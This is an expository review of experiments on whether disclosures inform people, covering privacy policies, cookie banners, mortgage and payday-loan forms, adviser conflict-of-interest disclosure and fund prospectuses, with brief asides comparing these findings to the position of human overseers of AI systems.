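Regulators and consumer groups have long recommended clear headings, concrete examples, direct language, sensible organisation and a readable font. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether these techniques matter when privacy is at stake. A market research firm ran their survey about risky sexual behaviour. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents believed their answers would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, a control group saw a blank screen, and everyone else saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one that followed all the recommendations to one that followed none.

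The policy was deliberately alarming. In the best-practice version, the researchers stated outright that they would sell the data, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. If a well-written notice can make people cautious, it should have done so here.

The researchers measured whether people understood the policy, how much they revealed about themselves and what they thought their rights were. The format had little or no effect on any of these, and satisfaction did not fall. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton told a conference, and so were those who had seen the blank screen. Ben-Shahar told Congress that a warning box modelled on the Nutrition Facts label on American food also did not change behaviour.

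Ben-Shahar and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with Ben-Shahar's earlier work, so they circulated a draft to colleagues before collecting any data. The blog post *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015) preserves the draft's abstract, in which they wrote that formatting would have "[no/a limited/a substantial] effect". Circulating the draft made it harder for them to change the question once they knew the answer, but it could not prevent them from choosing, even unintentionally, a setting in which few people would read anything.

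Wulf and Seizov (2022) report in *How to improve consumers’ understanding of online legal information* that the experiment's 1,484 participants spent very little time on the notices and answered few questions correctly in any condition. If the groups were equal, each had only about 200 people, so a comparison of two groups could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. The low scores and short reading times matter more for interpreting the result, because wording can't help someone who doesn't read it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better drafting does not attract readers, but weak evidence about how it affects people who are already reading.

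Another experiment from the same conference suggests that reading a policy closely is not enough to inform people either. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked 1,441 Americans to read excerpts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition or Google's policy on scanning emails. Some read older, vague wording that lawyers and a judge considered insufficient to authorise the practice, and others read newer, explicit wording. People appear to have read closely, but the wording had no measurable effect on whether they thought they had agreed to the practice. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even after reading the vague version. Strahilevitz argues that people other than lawyers rely on experience rather than the text, and that most already assume a company is allowed to do what it does.

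### Three formats compared

McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, took a different approach in 2008 by giving people specific questions to answer from the notice. They assigned 749 internet users to one of 15 notices, based on the policies of six companies such as Disney and IBM. Every company appeared as "Acme" so that its reputation would not influence the answers. The notices came in three formats:

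- Ordinary prose, as the company had written it.
- Privacy Finder, a standardised bulleted report that software generated from a machine-readable version of the policy.
- A layered notice, with a one-screen summary linked to the full policy.

Participants could look back at the notice while answering. There were three possible answers (yes, no, or the policy does not say), so someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

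| Question | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the website use cookies? | 91% | 2.3 minutes |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 61% | 4.7 minutes |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 60% | 5.3 minutes |
| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 46% | 6.7 minutes |

People did well when they could search for a word, such as "cookies", and much worse when they had to combine statements from different parts of the policy. One company's policy allowed "selected third parties" to use customers' information "for marketing purposes" without mentioning telephones.

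Layered notices made people faster but less accurate. On telemarketing, 28% of their readers answered correctly, compared with 39% for prose and 61% for Privacy Finder. Readers rarely clicked through to the full policy, so they usually missed what the summary left out. When asked about leaving the email list, 92% answered correctly with the one layered notice that gave the relevant text on its first screen, compared with 18% and 19% with the two that did not. Yet people rated layered notices as easier to understand than the other formats, the same kind of misjudgement as in the consent-form experiments.

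Privacy Finder's advantage on telemarketing may be less reliable than it looks. Some policies were so vague that "does not say" was arguably a fair answer, and McDonald and colleagues report that the statistical significance of the difference between formats depends on whether they count that answer as correct. The formats did not differ significantly on the question about sharing email addresses.

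Readability scores predicted readers' understanding poorly. Disney's policy had 6,329 words and the worst readability score, but 64% of its readers answered the email-sharing question correctly, compared with 55% for the shortest and most readable policy. All six policies were hard to read by ordinary standards, so the study cannot show how well people would understand an easy one. McDonald and colleagues had expected standard formats to help, but they advised against regulating the format of privacy policies, at least until someone had tested better formats.

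### Paying people to find red flags

A recent experiment produced much more encouraging results for simplification. *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues), published on the FTC's website in August 2025, measures a notice's clarity by how often it leads people to the right choice, and by how that changes as more money depends on the choice. Two of the five researchers work at the FTC.

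This measure requires knowing which choice is right, so the researchers invented a task in which 300 online participants each judged 36 privacy policies for imaginary apps. A policy consisted of statements about whether the app did certain things, such as using a phone's location. For each policy, participants saw a list of five practices to avoid, called "red flags". Each red flag had a 50% chance of being present, so a policy was equally likely to be good (two or fewer red flags) or bad (three or more).

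Participants then accepted or rejected the policy, which determined their chance of winning $8 if the computer picked that round for payment. Rejecting always gave them a 50% chance. Accepting a good policy raised the chance by *d* and accepting a bad one lowered it by *d*, where *d* was 0, 5 or 50 percentage points. At the highest stakes, the chance was therefore 100% for accepting a good policy and 0% for accepting a bad one.

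Each policy stated its practices either briefly, one per line, or within long, legalistic paragraphs. It covered either the five red flags alone or those five plus ten irrelevant practices.

The measure starts from accuracy, *A*(*d*), the share of correct choices at stakes *d*. Someone who rejects everything is right half the time and gains nothing. Reading the policies therefore raises the chance of winning by *d* × (*A*(*d*) − ½). If accuracy is 80% when *d* is 50 points, the gain is 50 × 0.3 = 15 points, compared with 25 for perfect choices.

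That gain leaves out the effort of reading, which the researchers infer from how accuracy changes with the stakes. Suppose people reading one notice are right 80% of the time even when nothing is at stake. Reading it must be easy. Suppose that with another notice they are right 60% of the time at zero stakes, and that accuracy climbs steadily to 80% at the highest stakes. Both notices lead to equally good choices when the stakes are high, but people make the effort that the second one requires only when it pays. The benefit after subtracting effort is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

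*N*(*d*) = ∫₀ᵈ (*A*(*t*) − ½) d*t*

With *d* at 50 points, this comes to 15 points for the first notice and 10 for the second, so the second takes readers extra effort equivalent to 5 points. Bucher and colleagues divide the net benefit by its maximum of 25 points to give a clarity score, here 60% and 40%. The inference about effort holds only if people weigh effort against reward, but the accuracy figures don't depend on that assumption.

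People made the best decisions with brief, focused policies at every level of stakes. Ten irrelevant statements worsened decisions more than wordiness did. The irrelevant statements made people reject more good policies, while wordiness made them accept more bad ones. Higher stakes did much more to stop people from rejecting good policies than from accepting bad ones, so a company with something to hide might benefit from wordiness even when its customers have a lot to lose.

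Standard readability formulas ignore a document's length, so they would miss the more harmful problem. However, only 62.3% of participants had a higher clarity score with the briefest policies than with the longest and wordiest, though each person judged too few policies for individual scores to be reliable.

The experiment is unusually direct evidence that more information can produce worse decisions, but the extra statements were chosen to be irrelevant. A real company writes one notice for everyone, and a paragraph about location tracking that one reader doesn't need may be what another needs. The experiment doesn't show a company how to decide what to cut.

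### Why the experiments disagree

Participants in the red-flags task had a reason to read the policies. They received $5 for taking part, could win $8 more and had to scroll to the end of every policy before choosing. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had less reason, because they had come to complete a survey and the notice only delayed them.

The task also had a correct choice, whereas there is no correct amount to reveal in a survey about sex. Someone who understands that a company will sell the answers may not mind, so unchanged behaviour could reflect either indifference or a failure to understand the policy. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ben-Shahar and Chilton also asked factual questions about the policy and found little or no improvement there either.

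Finally, participants in the red-flags task knew what they were looking for, because the five practices stayed on the screen above the policy. People rarely approach a real privacy notice with such a list. Wulf and Seizov studied a similar difference in an experiment with 835 people. Some imagined they were about to buy something online, and others that they were already in a dispute with the seller and needed to know their rights. Rewriting and redesigning the legal information improved understanding in both groups, but more in the dispute group. The new version used graphics and colour as well as plainer text, which may be why it helped even the people who were only about to buy.

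No one has put the same notices through both kinds of test, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. Most plausibly, clearer notices help people who already have a reason to read but do little to give others one. Professional overseers of AI systems resemble the paid participants in that reading is part of their job. But nobody can give them a complete list of red flags in advance, and an important part of their work is to notice problems that nobody has listed.

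### Cookie banners

European cookie banners put the notice where people cannot miss it. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores or reads most kinds of information on their device, including the cookies advertisers use to track people across sites. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the standard for valid consent. Most sites therefore show a banner asking visitors to accept or refuse.

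A consent banner gets visitors to notice the request, but it worsens the accumulation of disclosures because each site shows its own. FTC staff warn that people can get used to a disclosure and stop paying attention to it. A click on "accept" may then show only that the visitor wanted to see the page.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, visitors could refuse with a single click, and the site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Sites would no longer need consent for some low-risk uses, such as counting their own visitors. People could also set their preferences once, for example in a browser, and most websites would have to respect them, with an exception for media companies. The changes needed the agreement of the European Parliament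 and the EU's member governments to become law.

The browser setting would reduce accumulation more than any redesign of the banner, because one decision would replace hundreds. Privacy Finder relied on an earlier version of this idea, a standard called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, which let a browser check a site's machine-readable policy against its user's preferences. McDonald and Cranor noted in 2008 that popular browsers already supported the standard but most people were unfamiliar with it. American companies could choose whether to publish policies in that format, whereas the Commission's proposal would require websites to follow the browser's signal. The proposal's effect would still depend on how many people changed the setting and on what browsers did by default for everyone else.

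## Mortgage and other loan disclosures

Loans allow a stricter test of disclosure than privacy notices do. Researchers can offer people two loans that differ only in price, and anyone who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. Borrowers also have good reason to read, because a poor choice of mortgage can cost them thousands of dollars. Two economists at the FTC ran the best-known experiments on mortgage forms. One found that a true statement about how brokers earn their money led many people to choose the more expensive loan, and the other found that a redesigned form greatly improved understanding.

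### How a lender pays a broker

A mortgage broker arranges a loan between a borrower and a lender, and can earn money from both. The borrower pays an origination charge in cash when the loan closes. The lender may also pay the broker a "yield spread premium" if the borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's standard rate, because a loan with a higher rate is worth more to the lender.

Suppose a broker wants $4,000 for arranging a $100,000 mortgage. At the lender's standard rate, the borrower pays the whole $4,000. If the borrower accepts a rate three quarters of a percentage point higher, the lender might pay the broker $2,500, leaving the borrower to pay $1,500. The higher rate adds about $750 a year in interest, so after a little over three years it has cost the borrower more than the $2,500 it saved. The arrangement can suit people who are short of cash or expect to move soon.

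However, a broker can take the lender's payment without lowering the cash charge to match. *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort* (Woodward and Hall, 2012) describes a representative case in which the borrower pays $1,800 and the lender adds $2,300, although the broker's costs are only $2,400. A borrower who understood the arrangement could have insisted on paying about $100. In the paper's sample of federally insured mortgages from 2001, borrowers whose brokers received both cash and a lender payment paid twice as much in total as similar borrowers who paid no cash. The law at the time required disclosure of the lender's payment only at closing, long after the borrower had agreed to the deal.

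In July 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed that brokers disclose the payment much earlier, in the cost estimate that borrowers use to compare loans. HUD hoped that borrowers would see how much the broker was earning and bargain for a better deal. FTC staff were sceptical, because shoppers in other markets compare prices without knowing the retailer's markup. The staff worried that borrowers would focus on the broker's earnings instead of the cost of the loan.

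### The effect of one added fact

In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the proposal on 517 people in eight American shopping malls. All of them had taken out a mortgage in the previous three years or were shopping for one. Each person compared two pairs of loans. For each pair, an interviewer asked which loan would cost less, reminding them that the costs might be equal, and then asked which they would choose.

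In one pair, both loans were for $150,000 over 30 years at 5.75%, with the same monthly payment. They differed only in the charges due at the closing:

| Line on the form | Broker's loan | Direct lender's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Lender's payment to the broker | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Net origination charge | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total due from the borrower | $2,200 | $2,500 |

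In one pair, the broker's loan was $300 cheaper. The control groups saw a single origination charge for each loan, $1,200 for the broker's and $1,500 for the other, and no mention of the lender's payment. In the other pair, the two loans cost the same, but the broker's form disclosed a payment of $2,500. The forms identified the loans only by letters, so nobody could favour a loan because of their general view of brokers.

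Lacko and Pappalardo randomly assigned people to five groups of 103 or 104. Three groups saw the payment disclosed. One saw HUD's original version, one saw a revised version that moved the payment to a second page, and one saw the revised layout with wording by FTC staff, who called the payment a "rebate". The two control groups saw the original and revised layouts without the payment.

| Version of the form | Identified the cheaper loan | Would choose the more expensive loan | Recognised that equal loans cost the same |
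|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, no payment shown | 89% | 0% | 99% |
| Original layout, HUD's wording | 71% | 25% | 49% |
| Revised layout, no payment shown | 90% | 3% | 95% |
| Revised layout, revised wording | 72% | 16% | 53% |
| Revised layout, FTC wording | 63% | 27% | 57% |

All three versions made people significantly worse at comparing costs, and most differences between the versions were too small to be reliable. Careful rewording by consumer-protection staff did not solve the problem. Most of the mistakes favored the direct lender. When the loans cost the same, 45% of those who saw HUD's original version thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper, and only 5% thought the broker's was.

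This is stronger evidence than most of the consent and privacy experiments provide, because the added information both reduced understanding and worsened choices. Neither overload nor accumulation explains the result well, since the forms were short and participants had no time limit. The added fact was also true and relevant to bargaining with a broker, unlike the deliberately irrelevant statements in the red-flags experiment.

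### Why borrowers misread the payment

The most natural explanation is that people mistook the lender's $3,100 payment for an extra cost, since almost every other figure on the form was money the borrower owed. The payment actually reduced the borrower's bill. Others may have compared only the gross charges of $4,300 and $1,500. Participants' comments suggested both mistakes, as well as a third, the belief that a loan with a disclosed payment must have a higher interest rate, although both forms showed the same rate.

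Lacko and Pappalardo offer these explanations tentatively. Few of the people who chose wrongly mentioned the payment itself, which may mean that the larger gross charge caused most of the mistakes. If so, the result depends partly on how HUD presented the charges, because its proposal replaced a single charge with a gross charge, a deduction and a net charge. A form that kept the single charge and mentioned the payment separately might have caused fewer mistakes, but the experiment did not test one.

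People who could explain the payment also made mistakes. After the comparisons, interviewers pointed to the disclosure and asked what it meant. About a quarter of those who had seen it explained it correctly. Only 55% of the people who explained it correctly had answered both cost questions correctly, compared with 88% of the control groups, which had never heard of the payment. Some people may have merely repeated the words on the form, so the number of correct explanations probably overstates how many people understood it.

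The disclosure made people less confident, unlike the long consent form in the stroke experiment, whose readers felt as well informed as the other participants. When one loan was cheaper, 63% to 72% of people in the control groups were very certain of their answer, compared with 37% to 43% of those who saw the payment. But confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy, since 27% of the people who felt very certain after seeing the payment were wrong. Giving an overseer one more true fact could likewise move their sincere verdict further from the one they would reach if informed.

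### How far the broker result applies

Part of the harm came from disclosing the payment for only one of the two loans. A direct lender, such as a bank that lends its own money, also earns more from a higher interest rate, by collecting the interest or selling the loan for more. HUD's rule would have applied only to brokers, who by its definition arranged about a third of mortgages. The profit would then appear only on the broker's form, so a borrower could easily conclude that only the broker was making it. Lacko and Pappalardo suspect that borrowers would also misread two brokers' forms with payments of different sizes, but they did not test this.

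The experiment also made the payment unusually easy to notice. The researchers left out some detail from HUD's full form because participants might otherwise have missed the disclosure. Lacko and Pappalardo explain that the results therefore apply to borrowers who notice and read the disclosure. With the full form, fewer people might be misled, but fewer would also get the benefit HUD intended.

Participants received only $2 and were not really choosing a mortgage, so they may have read less carefully than real borrowers. But the control groups had no more at stake and did well, so low stakes cannot explain the difference between the groups. A more serious limitation is that real offers usually differ in several ways at once. Other differences could help borrowers see which loan is cheaper, or make them rely even more on the largest and most striking number.

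To illustrate what the mistake might cost, Lacko and Pappalardo assumed that 12.6% to 25.2% of the country's 11.1 million mortgage borrowers a year would each overpay by $300, for a total of $420 million to $839 million a year. They stress that this total is not a forecast, and it would require every borrower to face a choice like the one in the experiment.

American regulators later restricted the payments directly, barring lenders from paying brokers and loan officers according to a loan's interest rate. Woodward and Hall doubt that this rule changed the underlying incentives, because lenders can still recover the cost of arranging a loan by charging more interest. They think the rule mainly makes that part of the price harder to see.

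### A three-page form

*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) found that borrowers needed different information, rather than less information as the broker experiment might suggest. The study began with interviews of 36 people in Maryland who had taken out a mortgage within the previous four months and were asked to bring the documents. Most arrived happy with their mortgage, but many had loans that cost much more than they had believed, or that penalised them for repaying early. Some seem to have discovered this only during the interview. Some of the people who had misunderstood their loans had spent a lot of time comparing offers.

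The researchers then designed a new form, without trying to include everything the law required. It had one page summarising the main costs and two pages of detail. They removed confusing and less important items, such as the "amount financed", a technical figure that differs from the amount borrowed. They also added facts that the legally required forms left out, including the total loan amount, the total up-front charges and whether there was a penalty for early repayment. The required form said only that the borrower "may" have to pay one.

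In late 2005, 819 recent borrowers in 12 locations answered questions about hypothetical loans while looking at either the existing forms or the prototype. Those with the prototype answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for those with the existing forms. Eighty percent of prototype readers answered at least seven in ten questions correctly, compared with 29% of those who read the existing forms.

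| What the borrower had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| Interest rate | 32% | 20% |
| Large balloon payment | 30% | 30% |

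Many lenders gave customers more information than the law required, so Lacko and Pappalardo tested a version of the existing forms with extras such as the interest rate and the total settlement charges. A form that met only the legal minimum would probably have done worse.

The largest improvements came where the prototype stated a figure or warning that readers of the existing forms had to work out for themselves, such as total up-front charges. This is stronger evidence for selecting information to suit the decision than for shortening forms in general. The researchers wrote both the prototype and the questions, so the test favoured facts they considered important. That seems reasonable for the price of a loan, but it would be a bigger problem where people disagree about what readers need to know.

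With the existing forms, customers of prime lenders, which serve people with good credit, got 62% of the questions right, only slightly more than the 60% for customers of subprime lenders. The prototype raised both groups' scores by about the same amount, and the gains were larger for complicated loans (22 percentage points) than for simple ones (16 points).

Almost a quarter of readers using the prototype still could not say which of two loans was cheaper, and 41% could not state the size of the early repayment penalty. The prototype did not help at all with balloon payments, the large sums due at the end of some loans, even though the designers had highlighted them. A borrower who overlooks a balloon payment may budget comfortably for the monthly payments, then be unable to pay the final bill and lose the house. An average score of 80% does not show whether readers made mistakes this serious.

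### The combined American forms

For decades, American borrowers received two overlapping sets of mortgage disclosures, one about the cost of credit and the other about the cost of completing the purchase. Each set included one form that borrowers got when they applied and another that they got shortly before closing. In 2010 Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to combine the two sets. Borrowers now receive a three-page Loan Estimate after applying and a five-page Closing Disclosure before closing.

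The CFPB developed the forms over ten rounds of interviews with consumers. FTC staff praised the drafts but urged the CFPB to compare them with the existing forms in a controlled experiment before finalizing the rule.

Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports the experiment that followed, which involved 858 people in 20 locations. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years, and the others planned to do so within two years. In an hour-long session, each person used either the old or the new forms to answer questions about fixed-rate or adjustable-rate loans, some of them deliberately complicated.

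Across 39 questions, people with the old forms averaged 59.3% correct and those with the new forms 76.2%. The improvement was larger for comparing two loan offers (57.3% to 81.4%) than for understanding a single offer (70.0% to 80.5%). A lender may change the terms before closing, and the new forms also helped people compare the original offer with the final terms (54.9% to 69.0%).

Part of this gain came from the scoring, because anyone who got certain questions wrong skipped the follow-up questions and lost those marks too. When Kleimann Communication Group counted only the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the advantage fell from 16.9 points to 14.8, still a large improvement. People without recent mortgage experience benefited about as much as those with it.

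The new forms have been in use since October 2015, but the evidence from real borrowing is less clear than the laboratory result. According to CFPB's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020), a review of the rule's first five years, people who borrowed after the change were more likely than earlier borrowers to call their forms valuable and easy to understand. Loan officers, however, said that customers found the new forms harder to understand. Neither survey is strong evidence, because the borrowers reported only how clear the forms seemed, and the loan officers were volunteers recalling events from at least four years earlier.

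Borrowers' behaviour changed less than their test scores. After the new forms came into use, borrowers were more likely to apply to more than one lender, but most still applied for only one mortgage. Borrowers also became less likely to shop around for a closing agent. The survey compared different borrowers before and after the rule, so the forms may not have caused either change. Still, the pattern makes sense, because borrowers need at least two offers to benefit from a form that makes offers easy to compare.

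Woodward and Hall estimated that borrowers in 2001 typically considered two brokers at most, and that considering one more would have saved them a median of $981 on a $100,000 loan. A reminder to get another quote might have saved borrowers more than a better form that helped them choose between the offers they had. Lacko and Pappalardo suggested telling borrowers plainly that brokers and lenders do not necessarily offer them the cheapest loan.

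The CFPB found the evidence on whether the rule improved understanding to be "mixed, but leans positive". It lacked the data to determine whether the benefits exceeded the costs. A typical lender estimated that the change cost $146 per mortgage issued in 2015, about 2% of the cost of making one. These were one-time costs, largely for new software, policies and training, so the cost per mortgage would be much smaller if spread over all the mortgages issued since.

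The CFPB is reviewing the forms, and in July 2026 it asked for comments on whether the disclosure rules raise costs and limit access to credit (Wolak 2026, *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*). The request followed a presidential order on mortgage credit in March (Finkelstein 2026, *CFPB eyes TRID changes that could reshape closing disclosures*). By mid-October the CFPB had still not revised the forms, and a mortgage lawyer described the situation as a stalemate (Sexton 2026, *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*). The administration had also listed for revision the rule that restricts pay for brokers and loan officers, so that rule could change too.

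### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

In its broker proposal, HUD assumed that people who learn about an adviser's incentives will protect themselves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked some participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, and paid them more for accurate guesses. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser, another participant who had been able to examine the jar closely.

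Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was high. In half of the conflicted cases, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid, and the adviser knew the estimator would find out.

Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict of interest, about $20 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators did discount the advice more when they knew about the conflict, guessing about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3. But this extra $3 discount did not offset the $4 increase in the suggestions. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more.

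Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. An adviser who expects the client to discount a suggestion may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once the client has been warned. The broker study could not detect this problem because its loans were fixed in advance, whereas in real life the discloser can also respond to the disclosure.

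The participants were students playing a short game, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. Later experiments have produced mixed results. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found the same pattern when people estimated house prices. But *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, 2013) found no significant effect in a different advice game.

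In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice. Rejecting the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A borrower who learns about a broker's pay from the broker, and decides in front of them, has neither protection.

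The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice was less biased. This resembles Craswell's dynamic benefit, where a seller improves the product because others will see the facts. It can work even if clients are bad at correcting for bias, provided advisers can realistically earn a living without the conflict.

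These experiments show that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse, but not that it usually does. They also show that clients often fail to discount the advice by the right amount. This is unsurprising, because a client can know that an adviser gains from a high estimate without knowing how much the adviser has exaggerated.

### Payday loans and costs in dollars

In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse told people what they were likely to pay for a loan, whereas the broker disclosure told borrowers what someone else earned. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that fall due when the borrower next gets paid. A typical fee is $15 per $100 for two weeks. Borrowers who cannot repay on time often pay another fee to renew the loan, and may do so repeatedly.

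Payday lenders already had to disclose the annual percentage rate, which is about 390% for a two-week loan of $300 with a $45 fee. Many borrowers may find that rate hard to apply to a loan they expect to repay in two weeks. The $45 fee sounds manageable, and they may not add up the fees for renewing the loan.

Bertrand and Morse randomly varied what was printed on the envelopes in which a national chain of payday lenders gave borrowers their cash. One version compared the cost of a $300 payday loan ($45 over two weeks, $90 over one month and $270 over three months) with the cost of borrowing the same amount on a credit card at 20% interest ($2.50, $5 and $15). Other versions compared the loan's annual rate with the rates on other kinds of credit, or showed how often typical borrowers renewed their loans.

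The dollar comparison reduced borrowing from the chain by about 11% over the next four months. The other versions had smaller or less certain effects. Customers had already taken out a loan when they received the envelope, so it could only influence whether they borrowed again.

Borrowers could have calculated almost all of the dollar figures from the existing disclosure. The figures most likely helped because they were already worked out over a realistic period and shown beside a familiar alternative. The envelope was also hard to overlook because it held the cash. The FTC's prototype had a similar advantage because it stated totals instead of leaving borrowers to add them up.

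An 11% reduction is modest. Bertrand and Morse could see only the loans made by one company, so some customers may have borrowed elsewhere. Borrowing less can also leave people worse off, for example if they miss a rent payment or incur a costly overdraft instead. The experiment measured a change in behaviour, and calling it an improvement requires assuming that many borrowers had underestimated the cost.

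The evidence extends beyond one cooperating lender. In 2012 Texas began requiring payday lenders to give customers a disclosure based on similar ideas. Jialan Wang and Kathleen Burke, in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas* (2022), estimate that the disclosure reduced loan volume by about 12% in the first six months.

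## Investment prospectuses and company reports

A prospectus is the document that a company or fund must supply by law when it offers an investment to the public. Unlike the payday lender's envelope, which carried a single comparison, it covers almost everything an investor might want to know, including what they would own, what could go wrong and what they would pay. The prospectus for an American mutual fund, which pools many people's money and invests it in stocks or bonds, sometimes runs to hundreds of pages.

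A 2006 survey by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, found that two-thirds of investors did not read the prospectus before buying (cited in Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011, *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*). Reading would still be far more common among these investors than among the online shoppers that Bakos and colleagues tracked, though people may overstate their reading in a survey.

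### A prospectus of two to four pages

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, blamed the length and legal language of prospectuses. In December 2007 it proposed letting funds send buyers a Summary Prospectus of two to four pages, with the full version available on request. The summary would cover the fund's aims, costs, risks and past returns. The SEC expected the summary to improve investors' decisions and make the fund market more competitive. It later adopted the proposal with small changes.

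Beshears and colleagues tested the proposal within weeks of its release on 186 non-faculty Harvard employees. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four real stock funds and another $100,000 among four real bond funds. The researchers picked one of the two portfolios according to whether the high temperature at Boston's airport on a later date was odd or even. They then paid the participant 0.1% of that portfolio's final value, or about $100, on top of a $20 fee.

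A third of the participants received full prospectuses, a third received only summaries, and a third received summaries but could ask for the full versions, which very few did. People with full prospectuses spent an average of 31.2 minutes choosing funds, compared with 22.5 minutes for people with summaries. The funds they chose did not differ significantly in fees or past returns, and the summaries did not make people more confident.

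Saving almost nine minutes without making worse choices is a real benefit, though not the one the SEC had emphasised. Like most such experiments, this one could not show whether a shorter document would attract more readers. The team recruited 314 people but discarded the data from 125 of them because of errors in the materials. Including those data did not change the conclusions.

### What an entry fee costs over one month

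Many of the funds charged a one-time fee at purchase, known as a front-end load. Others had no purchase fee but had higher yearly costs and usually took 1% from anyone who sold within a year. Which kind is cheaper depends on how long the investor plans to hold the fund.

Suppose a fund has a 2% entry fee. Of every $100 the investor pays, only $98 goes into the fund. To catch up with an otherwise identical fund that has no entry fee, the $98 must grow faster by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.0204. The extra return this requires depends on how long the investor holds the fund:

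- Over ten years, about 0.2% a year.
- Over one year, about 2%.
- Over one month, about 2% in that month alone, which is equivalent to (1/0.98)¹² − 1 ≈ 27% a year.

Beshears and colleagues give the last figure as 24 percentage points because they use logarithmic returns. Either way, nobody could reasonably expect one ordinary fund to beat a similar one by that much. Yearly costs hardly matter over a month, since a fund charging 2% a year takes only about 0.17% in that time. An investor who will sell after a month should therefore choose the funds with the lowest entry and exit fees and ignore almost everything else.

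The researchers had told a random half of the participants that their payment would depend on one-month returns, and the other half that it would depend on one-year returns. Those with the one-month horizon chose funds whose entry and exit fees averaged 3.00%, two percentage points above the lowest available. The summary did not correct this mistake, and given the margins of error, it is unlikely to have reduced total fees in the one-month groups by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

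Participants' ratings suggest that the problem arose after they read the summary. When they rated 11 factors by importance, fees came sixth, while the fund's performance over the past year and since its launch were both in the top three. The summary listed the fees but did not explain that they should determine the choice of fund for a one-month investment.

The stakes were also small. Participants received only 0.1% of the portfolio's value, so a mistake that cost the $100,000 portfolio 2%, or $2,000, cost them about $2. Someone who noticed the fee might reasonably have decided not to think hard about it. Savers with their own money at risk provide a better test.

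### Letters to savers

*Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) reports five randomised trials with 124,000 customers of British savings providers, conducted in collaboration with the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. British providers often advertise accounts with good interest rates and pay less on older ones, so many customers could earn more by moving to an otherwise equivalent account with the same provider. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have earned them an average of $190 in the first year.

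The better choice is clearer here than with payday loans, because hardly anyone benefits from a lower interest rate on the same kind of account.

| What customers received | Effect on switching |
|---|---|
| Better available rates, on the front page of a mailing | Rose from 3% to 6% |
| Better available rates, but not on the front page | None |
| A switching form that needed only a signature | Rose from 3% to 12% |
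| Well-timed emails or text messages about a rate cut | Rose by 4 to 5 percentage points |
| Average across all the trials | Rose from 8.7% to 9.5% |

The form had the largest effect, but it gave customers no extra information about interest rates. Customers in its comparison group also received a letter showing the better rates, so the gain of nine percentage points came from making it easier to switch. Even then, 88% of customers who received the form did not switch.

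In follow-up surveys, customers underestimated how much they could gain and overestimated how long switching would take. Many said they had ignored the disclosure for this reason. The letters could have corrected their estimates of the gain, but only for people who read them. Adams and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the fixed effort of paying attention at all, which would explain why a clearer table on an inside page had no effect.

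### Professional readers

Unlike savers, who may have little reason to study a letter from their bank, fund managers and the financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings are trained and paid to read what companies disclose, and they can lose money or their reputation by missing something. This makes them the closest human parallel to expert overseers of AI systems.

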